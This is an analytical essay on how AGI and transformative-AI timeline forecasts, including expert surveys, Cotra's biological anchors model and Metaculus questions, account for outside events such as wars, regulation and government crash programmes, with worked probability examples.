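# How AGI timeline reports count events that would delay or speed up AI

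## What a timeline forecast is and how outside events enter it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do. No agreed test for it exists, so researchers who forecast its arrival write their own definitions, most of which compare machines with human workers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" because they thought "artificial general intelligence" would associate the questionnaire with one school of thought. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the term for their 2023 survey but defined it more strictly, requiring machines to do every task better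 and more cheaply than human workers.

A related term, transformative AI, means AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said in an interview with Filan (2021) on his AI risk podcast that transformative AI would make economic growth ten times faster, so that an economy that now doubles every 25 years would double every two and a half. The definition leaves open whether one program or many would bring this about, and whether they would think like people. Cotra granted that this breadth makes the definition somewhat less concrete.

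The choice of definition determines whether some events count as delays. For example, a law that forbids companies to sell AGI but lets them build it would not change the date in Grace and colleagues' survey, because they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The same law would push back the date in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which requires that the systems exist and are at work on a large scale.

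A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. Forecasters usually specify it at a few points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. Grace and colleagues, for example, took three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and averaged the curves. Newspapers and other researchers then quote a single number from the curve, the headline forecast, which may be the year at which the probability reaches 50% or the probability of arrival by a fixed year such as 2043.

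Events can change this curve in different ways. A war that delays AI research by five years shifts the curve to the right. A catastrophe that permanently ends research keeps the curve below some ceiling, and if a forecaster considers this likely enough, the curve may never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom allowed for this with a box marked "never". An unlikely event that would cause a long delay barely moves the 50% year and mostly affects the later years, which few readers look at.

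### The forecasts

Six bodies of work show the main methods between them.

- Expert surveys put the question to researchers. Besides the poll by Müller and Bostrom there is a series that Katja Grace and co-workers ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, beginning with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The surveys forecast the year in which machines could match or outdo human workers.
- Cotra's biological anchors report, which she presented in the 2020 post *Draft report on AI timelines*, forecasts the year in which a developer could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI model.
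- Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extends Cotra's approach with a model of economic growth. He forecasts how long AI will take to get from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, and derives a year for AGI along the way.
- The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). Dates for advanced AI were among its many questions, and Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, brings them together.
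- Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper in 2023 for an essay contest that Open Philanthropy held. They forecast the probability of transformative AGI by 2043.
- Scenario forecasts are dated stories of how AI development might go. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the best-known one, *AI 2027*, in April 2025, and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, revises the group's dates.

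### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption is true. "AGI by 2043 is 50% likely if nothing major disrupts research" is conditional. An unconditional forecast covers every case, including those in which something major disrupts research.

Suppose that a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043 without a disruption. She thinks a disruption, perhaps a war, is 20% likely before then, and that AGI would still have a 20% chance of arriving in time if one happened. Her unconditional forecast weights each case by its own chance:

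P(AGI by 2043) = P(no disruption) × P(AGI, given no disruption) + P(disruption) × P(AGI, given a disruption)

= 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40 + 0.04 = 44%

The forecast falls six points, from 50% to 44%, because the disruption has a 20% chance of happening and would lower the chance of AGI by 2043 by 30 points, from 50% to 20%. If the disruption were half as likely, the forecast would fall three points. Even if the disruption ruled out AGI by 2043, a 20% chance of it would lower the forecast by only ten points, to 40%. Lowering the forecast to 30% would take a disruption that is at least 40% likely, and at exactly 40% it would have to rule out AGI by 2043. So a remark that war "could delay AGI" has no definite effect on a forecast until someone estimates both how likely the war is and how much it would lower the chance of AGI by the forecast date.

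The forecaster's two figures are consistent, since her 50% assumes no disruption while her 44% allows for it. Readers who compare her 50% with a colleague's unconditional 50% may wrongly think the two agree. If he shares her views about disruption, his forecast for a world without disruption must be 57.5%, since 0.8 × 0.575 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.5.

All of this assumes that events can only delay AI. An event that sped up AI would add another term to the sum, with a chance of AGI above 50%.

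### Four places for an outside event

From here on, an outside event is a discrete event that changes the pace of AI but is not part of the trend a forecaster extrapolates, such as a war, a pandemic, a law or a government crash programme. A forecaster can exclude such an event by assumption, represent it with a model parameter, list it with its own probability, or include it in a story.

Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents to assume that scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption", and Grace and colleagues used the same clause in their main question. The assumption is reasonable because, as Grace and colleagues point out, AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical forces that shape AI's path. An expert on neural networks may have nothing useful to add about a conflict in the Taiwan Strait, for example. But the resulting forecast is conditional, so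 readers have to look elsewhere for the probability of a major disruption and its effect on the timeline. They also have to guess what respondents took "major" to mean.

Assumptions can also be unstated. Anyone who extends a trend line to 2043 assumes that nothing will interrupt the trend. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out that Cotra's report leaves out events outside the model that could hamper development. Davidson lists the omission of various delays among his framework's limitations.

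A parameter is a number that the modeller feeds into a model, and an outside event can enter a forecast by changing it. For example, a modeller might assume that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) as today's largest training run. That is four orders of magnitude, or four factors of ten. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling, AGI arrives in eight years. If a war halves that pace for the first four years, developers cover one order of magnitude in that time and need six more years for the other three, so AGI arrives after ten years. If a crash programme instead raises the pace to three quarters of an order of magnitude a year for the first four years, developers cover three orders in that time and need two more years for the last, so AGI arrives after six years.

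The same parameter can therefore represent a two-year delay or a two-year gain. But if a modeller enters 0.4 instead of 0.5, readers can't tell whether she has a blockade in mind or just a slow chip industry unless she explains.

A forecast can also list outside events and give each one a probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do this for five kinds of derailment, meaning an outside event that pushes AGI past the date in question: regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemic and depression. They estimate the chance of avoiding each one and multiply the chances together. This gives the same answer as the weighted sum above if each probability is the chance that an event derails AGI, not just the chance that it happens. In the worked example, a disruption cuts the chance of AGI from 50% to 20%, so it delays AGI past the date in three out of every five cases where it would otherwise have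 arrived in time. A 20% chance of disruption is therefore a 12% chance of derailment, and 0.88 × 0.5 is again 44%. A forecaster who entered the full 20% as the chance of derailment would get 40%, and would be unintentionally assuming that every disruption pushes AGI past the date.

A list of possible events can include advances as well as setbacks. AI Impacts' *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* catalogues developments that might come before AGI and tags each with what it could affect, including timelines. One entry covers research tools that might speed up technological progress.

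A scenario forecast is a story in which the outside event happens. The writer might have a navy blockade Taiwan in a particular month, which cuts off the chip supply and leads a government to pool its companies' computers. Unlike a single probability, a scenario can show how one event leads to another. It can also show how the same event both delays and speeds up AI. But the reader can't learn from it how likely the blockade is. A story with ten independent events, each 70% likely, has less than a 3% chance of coming true in full, so a writer who includes a war may expect one or may only be giving an example of what could happen.

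One forecast can account for outside events in more than one of these places. A modeller may well represent investment as a parameter, assume that no wars happen, and mention regulation in a paragraph at the end.

### Accelerating events and built-in speed-ups

Outside events can also bring AGI forward. A government might start a crash programme, investment might suddenly surge, or legislators might repeal a law that had held developers back.

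A built-in speed-up is acceleration that a model generates from its own variables. The standard example is AI that does AI research. Better AI automates more of the work of designing chips and algorithms, so both improve faster, which leads to still better AI. In Davidson's model, this loop makes software, hardware and the economy grow faster and faster as AI takes over more tasks, without requiring any government decision.

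Running the model many times from identical starting values distinguishes a built-in speed-up from an accelerating event. The built-in speed-up occurs at the same point in every run and is certain once the variables reach that point. An accelerating event happens in only some possible futures, so a forecaster who wants to count it has to assign it a probability.

Some cases are hard to classify. Davidson's model contains a "wake up" threshold: once AI can readily automate a certain share of tasks, investors and other actors notice its value and spending grows faster. This is a built-in speed-up because the model triggers it every time, even though it resembles an investment boom. A government crash programme is an outside event if it is a response to the threat of war. If the government starts it because AI has become impressive, it could be either, depending on whether the modeller ties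 the programme to AI's progress or gives it a separate chance of happening. The same is true of laws, which AI's progress may also prompt.

Much of the dispute over timelines depends on this distinction. The 50% in the worked example could include the effect of AI research speeding itself up and still give no weight to a crash programme. A forecaster who starts from such a figure and subtracts probability for wars and regulation has counted outside events in one direction only. If critics say she has ignored events that would speed up AI, she may reply that her starting figure already includes acceleration, but that would be true only of AI research speeding itself up.

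The opposite mistake is to count an event twice. If a modeller measures the growth of spending during an investment boom and extends it to 2043, the trend already includes the boom, so adding "investment boom" as an accelerating event counts it again. A modeller can also count a delay twice, for instance by measuring a trend over pandemic years and then adding the pandemic as a delaying event.

### Five questions for every forecast

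Five questions show how a forecast treats an outside event.

1. Is the event named? "War over Taiwan" is a name, while "major negative disruption" covers whatever the respondent happens to think of.
2. Does it have a probability? The disruption in the worked example has one, 20%.
3. Does it have a size? This can be a number of years or a drop in the chance of AGI by a date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders separate size from probability for depressions, where they estimate how likely a depression is and then how likely it would be to push AGI past 2043.
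4. Which direction is allowed? A forecaster may let events only delay AGI, only hasten it, or do either.
5. Is it in the headline forecast? The disruption is in the 44% and absent from the 50%, and a press report could quote either number.

The answer to the fifth question can be awkward. A forecaster can't calculate an event's effect on the headline number without a probability and a size, but can still adjust the number by judgement. Cotra, speaking to Filan, described smoothing out a model's output to account for considerations outside the model. An event included this way affects the headline, but nobody else can check by how much.

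## Surveys that assume no major disruption

The best-known surveys of AI researchers on when AGI will arrive ask respondents to set aside major disruptions to research, such as wars and pandemics. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and then asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues, who run a series of surveys at the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, put the same sentence before their own question. The well-known dates from these surveys all depend on that assumption.

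### The case for the assumption

If a survey doesn't ask AI researchers to assume that no major disruption happens, their answers depend on both how hard they think the remaining technical problems are and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Their expertise covers only the first. Suppose two respondents both answer 2050. One thinks the problems are hard, while the other thinks they are fairly easy but expects a war between great powers in the 2030s. If both assumed that no war happens, the second might answer 2038, which would reveal their disagreement about AI.

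The assumption also helps readers compare surveys from different years. AI Impacts ran its second survey between June and August 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine and in the third year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Respondents were presumably more worried about disruption than in 2016. If they had allowed for it, their dates might have moved later without any change in what they thought about AI. Müller and Bostrom also tried to phrase their questions so that readers could compare the answers with those of earlier polls. Changes in wording can make comparison harder. In 2019 Zhang and co-workers ran a follow-up to the first AI Impacts survey but altered many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of their data directly with its own.

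Readers who want an unconditional forecast can use the weighted sum from the previous section to combine the survey's figure for a world without disruption with estimates of a disruption's probability and effect from someone who studies wars or pandemics. If the risk of war rises, they can update its probability without a new survey. They couldn't do this if the survey answers already included each respondent's unstated guess about war, because they couldn't remove those guesses.

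Finally, many people who use these surveys are preparing for AI. Someone planning a research programme on AI safety needs to know how long she has if AI research continues, and she won't need the plan if a nuclear war ends that research for good. This is a strong reason to leave out catastrophes that end research, but a weaker reason to leave out setbacks of about five years, since a planner would want to know about the extra time.

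All this works only if respondents follow the instruction and readers remember it.

### How the wording developed

Early polls did not explicitly tell respondents to assume no major disruption, at least as Müller and Bostrom quote them. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, the organisers asked for "the earliest" that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The word "earliest" may have led some of them to assume that nothing would go wrong, though the wording did not require this.

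In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 participants at a conference on machine intelligence and began their question with "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The median respondent gave 2050 as the year by which there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The condition excludes only global catastrophes that halt progress, so respondents should still have allowed for lesser setbacks, such as a ten-year depression that halved research budgets.

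Müller and Bostrom's wording a year later excludes many more events, because a disruption only has to be major and negative. Their respondents were told to ignore more possible delays, so the wording alone should probably have led to earlier dates. Their median was 2040, ten years earlier than in the previous survey. But the respondents also came from different groups and answered a question with a different definition, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the wording.

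Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, and 170 replied. The median year given for a 50% chance was 2040 among participants at two AGI conferences, 2048 among participants at a philosophy of AI conference, and 2050 among both members of the Greek association for AI and the field's hundred most-cited authors.

The first AI Impacts survey followed in 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) states that almost all its questions are identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and it includes the full sentence about disruption in its question on high-level machine intelligence.

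The group surveyed respondents for the next edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the main results but doesn't mention any assumption about disruption. The new edition very probably kept the assumption, since Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that her team has used almost entirely identical questions every year. The exceptions she names are small edits to the descriptions of individual tasks and new questions.

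| Year of survey | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 35 | Match human-level intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 (AI Impacts) | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2022 (AI Impacts) | 738 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
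| 2023 (AI Impacts) | 2,778, of whom 1,714 answered this question | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| 2024 (AI Impacts) | 1,580 | Same as 2016 | 2042 |

Only the last row is current, and even the 2042 date comes from answers that are nearly two years old. According to Portfolio, the survey team also thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journal where the team found its names.

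The 50% years in the table are calculated in different ways. The 2040 in the second row is the median of the 50% years given by Müller and Bostrom's respondents. The mean is 2081, because some respondents chose very distant years from a menu that ran to the year 5000. The AI Impacts figures are the years when the average of the respondents' probability curves crosses 50%.

### What the sentence excludes

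Müller and Bostrom do not explain why they told respondents to assume no "negative disruption" rather than no "disruption". The word "negative" matters because respondents have to ignore a war that closes laboratories, but should allow for an investment boom or a government crash programme if they think one is possible.

The forecaster in the previous section's worked example gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2043 without a disruption and 44% overall. Suppose she reached her 50% as follows. If research continues at its current pace, she sees a 40% chance. She also thinks that, as long as no disruption happens, there is a one-in-four chance of a crash programme, which would raise the figure to 80%. The two cases together give 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 50%. She now has three defensible answers to what sounds like one question:

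- 40% if AI simply follows its current trend
- 50% if nothing bad happens, which is what the surveys ask for
- 44% when she counts everything

The survey answer is the highest of the three estimates because it includes the event that would speed AI up but excludes the one that would slow it down. Readers who treat it as an extrapolation of the trend will therefore think the trend is faster than the respondent believes, and those who treat it as an overall forecast will think AGI is more likely than she does.

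A war might lead a government to start a crash AI programme. A respondent who sets the war aside presumably sets the programme aside too, so the assumption of no major disruption can also exclude some events that would speed up AI. However, it is unclear whether a war that speeds up AI research counts as a negative disruption to science.

The phrase "human scientific activity" causes a different problem because it refers to science as a whole. If a government banned large training runs, chemists and biologists would carry on as before. A respondent who takes the sentence literally would therefore still allow for such a ban, or for a collapse in AI investment that spared the rest of science. Regulation of AI is also one of the five derailments in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' paper. Another respondent might reasonably take the sentence to mean that nothing bad happens to AI research. The two could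 give different years even if they held the same views about AI and regulation.

### Whether respondents notice it

AI Impacts asks some survey respondents about high-level machine intelligence and others about the "full automation of labor", which means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Only the first question includes the instruction to assume no major negative disruption, so the surveys accidentally test the effect of that instruction. The two milestones look nearly the same, since occupations consist of tasks, but in 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. In the 2024 edition, the years were 2042 and 2098.

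Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. One possibility they mention is that respondents to the automation question, who weren't told to assume otherwise, allowed for major disruption to science. If so, respondents do notice the instruction to assume no major disruption, and it has a very large effect on their answers.

Expected disruption is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between the two forecasts. The 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which suggests roughly 30% by 2037. They gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. For expected disruption alone to bring 30% down to 10%, respondents would have to see at least a two-in-three chance of a disruption within fourteen years that ruled out full automation by 2037, and hardly any of them can have thought that.

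Grace and colleagues' other explanations seem more promising. Before the question on full automation, respondents were asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have had physical work in mind, or have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible. The sentence about disruption might account for a few years of the gap, but the comparison can't show how many, because the two questions differ in too many other ways.

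The "never" answers in Müller and Bostrom's older survey are weaker evidence. Respondents were supposed to assume that science would continue, but 16.5% said the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 90%. Anyone who answered "never" because of a possible catastrophe had missed that instruction. Most of these answers probably came from doubts about the technology, though, because 17.8% had answered an earlier question by saying that no method would ever contribute to such a machine.

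Respondents may not weigh every phrase. In the 2023 survey, half of them were given probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that, for the same event, the first group put the 50% year 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. People whose answers depend this much on the format may not have thought hard about what "major" means.

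Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that her team tested its questions on people who explained aloud what they thought the questions meant. These tests could show whether people notice the sentence that assumes no major disruption, but she doesn't report what the testers made of it. The criticisms she answers there are mostly about other matters, such as the response rate, the sources of funding and whether people who write 5% mean a much smaller chance. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's earlier questionnaire and told them it was biased, but his complaint was that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

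AI Impacts could easily test how much respondents adjust for the sentence about disruption. It already assigns different versions of some questions at random, including three versions of its question on human extinction. It could remove the sentence from the question on high-level machine intelligence for half the respondents and compare the two halves' answers. A third version of the machine intelligence question, with only the word "negative" removed, would show whether anyone had been allowing for crash programmes.

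### How the condition gets lost

The abstract by Grace and colleagues gives a 50% chance by 2047 "if science continues undisrupted". The sentence that respondents saw was longer and included the word "negative". Without that word, readers could think that respondents had set booms aside as well.

Others leave out the condition, and Müller and Bostrom were among the first to do so. Their abstract gives the median respondent's estimate as a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050, without mentioning the assumption. The trade publication PYMNTS reported the 2023 result under the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on AGI forecasts, also reports 2047 as the year with a 50% chance and attaches no condition.

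Statisticians can also lose the assumption of no major negative disruption when they combine survey answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merges the answers on high-level machine intelligence with those on full automation into a single estimate. This makes sense if the two questions are about the same event. But only the first group of respondents had made the assumption, so the combined curve mixes conditional and unconditional forecasts.

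How much this assumption matters depends on how likely a disruption is and how long it lasts. Suppose someone reads the 2023 survey when it comes out and thinks there is a 25% chance of a war in the next year or two that would set AI research back by twenty years. If the war happens, the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 falls from 50% to 10%, the survey's figure for 2027. Her overall figure for 2047 is therefore 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%. The survey's curve rises by about two points a year between 2027 and 2047, and if it keeps rising at that pace, she reaches 50% in 2052. That is five years later than the date in a newspaper report that "experts expect human-level AI by 2047", even if she agrees with the experts about everything to do with AI.

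A smaller disruption would have little effect. A 10% chance of a five-year delay moves the 50% year by about six months, compared with the 17-year difference between the two ways of asking the question. Dropping the condition is therefore a serious mistake for someone who fears a world war or a very long interruption, but a minor one for someone who expects at worst a brief recession.

She should also be careful about moving the date earlier than 2047 to account for a crash programme she thinks is likely. Respondents were free to allow for crash programmes, and if they did, she would be counting the same programme twice. The published results don't show whether they did.

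### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and receive scores for accuracy, avoids most of this by asking about what will actually happen. One of its questions on AGI is when developers will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to catch it out can send it text, images and audio
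- assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people
- reach high scores on a broad test of knowledge and on a set of programming problems

Metaculus's criteria all concern the AI system. If a war holds up AI research for ten years, a qualifying system will be announced later, and if a crash programme speeds research up, it will be announced earlier. In either case, forecasters who allowed for the event will score better than those who didn't. A Metaculus date is therefore meant to be unconditional, whereas a survey date applies only if nothing major goes wrong.

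The one exception is a catastrophe bad enough to end Metaculus. Nobody would be left to score forecasts, so a forecaster who cares only about her score has no reason to allow for such a catastrophe. Her date then implicitly assumes that civilisation survives, which is close to the condition that Sandberg and Bostrom stated in 2011.

Metaculus and the surveys are also hard to compare because they define their targets differently and ask different people. The Metaculus system has to pass four tests, while high-level machine intelligence has to outdo human workers at every task, and a machine could manage the first long before the second. The disruption sentence can also move survey dates in either direction. It makes them earlier if respondents would otherwise have allowed for wars that only delay AI, and later if respondents think a war would set off a crash programme that more than made up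 for the damage. The gap between a Metaculus date and a survey date therefore can't show how much the sentence matters.

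## Outside events in the biological anchors report

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when a developer could afford it. Cotra used a forecasting model rather than a survey, so she had no respondents to instruct about wars or pandemics. None of the forecasting model's inputs represents a war, a depression or a new law. Such an event could change the forecast only if someone worked out which input it would affect and by how much.

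### How the model works

Cotra first asks how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Nobody has trained such a model, so she takes reference points, or anchors, from biology. A human brain may perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years. If machines learned as efficiently as people, training would take about that many. Cotra doubts that they do, and her median for this anchor is about 10,000 times higher. For her highest anchor, she adds up the operations in all animal brains since the first neurons evolved, roughly 10⁴¹.

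Cotra puts most of her weight on three hypotheses with mid-range estimates, which assume a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. To estimate the computation needed to train it, she multiplies the operations per second of experience by the length of one training example and by the number of examples, which grows with the size of the network. The hypotheses differ in the length of an example, which she calls the horizon. A network that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a research project might act for months before anyone can judge the result.

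| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network with examples of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Network with examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Network with examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
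| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution figure | not estimated | 10% |

The range around each median is wide. Cotra trims the low end of the ranges, because companies would probably have trained a transformative model already if it took so little computation, and then combines the ranges according to their weights.

She next estimates how much computation a developer could buy in each future year, using three trends:

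- The price of computation halves every two and a half years.
- Better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts her assumption at about 30% progress a year in his 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, until it hits a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

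For each year, Cotra multiplies the budget by the number of operations a dollar buys, adjusts for better algorithms, and finds how much of her distribution lies at or below the result. According to Alexander's earlier review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra's probability of transformative AI this century can't exceed 90%, because she gives a 10% chance that all six hypotheses about the computation required are too low, and assumes that nobody will develop it this century if they are. That 10% represents technical difficulty, not a catastrophe that ends research.

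### Outside events in the text and the inputs

Cotra's chapter on the amount of computation needed for training doesn't mention any war, depression, regulation, catastrophe or government project. The only arms race it discusses is one among early humans that may have favoured intelligence. She had little reason to discuss such events there, because a war changes who can afford a training run but not how many operations the run needs.

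Outside events matter more for when a developer could afford the training run. But the inputs to that estimate are the price of computation, algorithmic progress, spending and economic growth, and none of them has a separate term for a war, a depression or a catastrophe. The forecast therefore assumes that no catastrophe happens, but doesn't state this as a condition the way the surveys do. Alexander makes this point in reply to a critic who thought the whole model rested on chips continuing to improve. He calls continued improvement one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth.

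Hadshar quotes a passage in which Cotra mentions regulation while discussing the model's errors. Cotra expects the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, around 2025. Even if developers could afford the computation, she writes, datasets, robustness testing or "regulatory compliance" might hold them up. She doesn't estimate how likely this is or how long it would last. She seems to mean the time needed to comply with rules, not a law banning large training runs, because she says a few years isn't long to build up key infrastructure.

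Cotra expects the model to underestimate the chance of transformative AI by around 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different route to it by then. For dates 10 to 50 years away, she doesn't know whether this error is larger than the opposite one, which makes the estimate too high. She therefore uses the model's output as a rough estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. Her date of 2052 makes no allowance for a war or a depression, although using the output this way makes it look like an unconditional forecast. Neither error has anything to do with such events, so the allowance would be missing even if the two errors cancelled out exactly.

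The biological anchors report uses state projects only as a benchmark for spending. Cotra drew on past megaprojects, such as the Manhattan Project, when she capped spending at 1% of GDP. According to Alexander's review, the Manhattan Project took about 0.5% of US GDP at its height. In Cotra's model, spending therefore reaches wartime levels without a war, as companies' budgets gradually grow. She gives this outcome no probability because she treats it as the end point of a trend.

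The only discrete event Cotra discusses is a technical "breakthrough" that would make it feasible to train a transformative model when it had previously been impossible. She distinguishes this from steady improvements in algorithms. A breakthrough would make transformative AI arrive sooner, and the possibility of one is why she calls her assumption about the last 10% "somewhat conservative".

Part of the dispute over the report is whether 2052 is a forecast of transformative AI or only of affordable computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected AI much sooner, criticized the method in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of the criticism was about how the computation estimates relate to an overall view of timelines. On that reading, anyone who wants an overall view has to add the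 outside events separately.

In a comment on his own forecast, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one forecaster gives an unconditional median of 20 to 30 years, after allowing for model uncertainty and "all potential delays", including substantial regulation. He mentions no event that might speed AI up. Another commenter replied that the effect of regulation is very uncertain and that the forecaster should leave a significant chance of almost no delay.

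### Where a shock would enter

Cotra multiplies the budget by the operations per dollar and by the gain from better algorithms, so an outside event can enter the model through any of the three. A blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would raise the price of computation. A depression would cut budgets, while a state project would raise them or the cap on them.

For example, a 2025 budget of $1 billion buys about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in the model. With better algorithms, these are worth about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations using 2020's methods. The median of the medium-horizon hypothesis, 3 × 10³⁴, is about 20 million times higher. Each year budgets grow by a factor of 1.41, operations per dollar by 1.32 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.3, for a combined factor of 2.4. At that rate developers need 19 years to close the gap, so they can afford the training run in 2044. This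 calculation leaves out the cap on spending, which takes effect in about 2042 and would add roughly a year.

Suppose a blockade makes computation four times as expensive, and prices then fall at the old rate from the higher level. In every later year developers can afford a quarter of what they otherwise could. The delay is the time it takes to grow by a factor of four:

delay = log(4) ÷ log(2.4) ≈ 1.6 years

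Other shocks work in the same way. The sizes below are only illustrations.

| Event | Change to the model | Effect on the 2044 date |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Computation costs four times as much | 1.6 years later |
| Depression | Budgets stay flat for five years, then grow as before | 2 years later |
| State project | Budgets rise tenfold | 2.6 years earlier |
| State project | The cap rises from 1% to 3% of GDP | None without the cap; about 1 year earlier with it |

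The last row shows that raising the cap has no effect until spending reaches it, so a crash programme in 2030 would have to raise the budget itself. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* describes a government project that pools private companies' computing resources and invests a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. Pooling computers would make a larger training run possible even without new money.

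Cotra gives a probability of about 8% by 2030 and 46% by 2050, so her curve rises by about two points a year. A blockade that was certain to happen and caused a 1.6-year delay would therefore lower the 2050 figure by about three points. At a 20% chance of a blockade, the figure falls by less than one point.

These effects are small because Cotra's uncertainty about the requirement is so large. The medians in her table span 13 orders of magnitude, from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, while a fourfold price rise is about 0.6 orders of magnitude.

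The example may understate the damage, though. The model assumes that anyone with enough money can buy chips, so it can't represent a blockade that leaves almost none for sale. A shock could also change a growth rate permanently. If prices took five years to halve instead of two and a half, the 2044 date would become three and a half years later. One event can also change several inputs at once. A war that made computation four times as expensive and led a government to quadruple the budget would not change the date.

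### Whether long trends already contain past shocks

The best argument for leaving shocks out is that their effects are already in the data. Computation became cheaper for decades, through the oil crises of the 1970s, the dot-com crash and the financial crisis of 2008. A forecast that extends that trend already allows for as many recessions as the trend contained, so subtracting for a future recession would count it twice. Cotra's evidence on algorithms is similar. The time that commercial software needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on the same hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017, despite two American recessions.

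A trend can only reflect the kinds of shock that happened during the years it covers. Cotra's main source on algorithms covers six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, a period with no global recession, pandemic or war between great powers. Neither that series nor the longer one on optimisation software includes anything like a blockade of Taiwan or a ban on large training runs. The long record of chip prices is also little help in estimating the effect of a blockade, because manufacturers have depended on Taiwan for the most advanced chips only in recent years.

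The argument is weakest for spending. Cotra extended a short trend to reach $1 billion in 2025, then used her judgement to choose a slower doubling time after that. Developers had been spending large sums on single training runs for only a few years, so the record was too short to include a depression or a war.

Future shocks may also differ from past ones. A commenter on *Timelines to Transformative AI* argues that social and political factors might account for much of the uncertainty if transformative AI seems less than ten years away and the public can see models improving. Cotra measured her trends when few governments paid attention to AI, so those trends can't be used to predict how governments will react once they think transformative AI is close.

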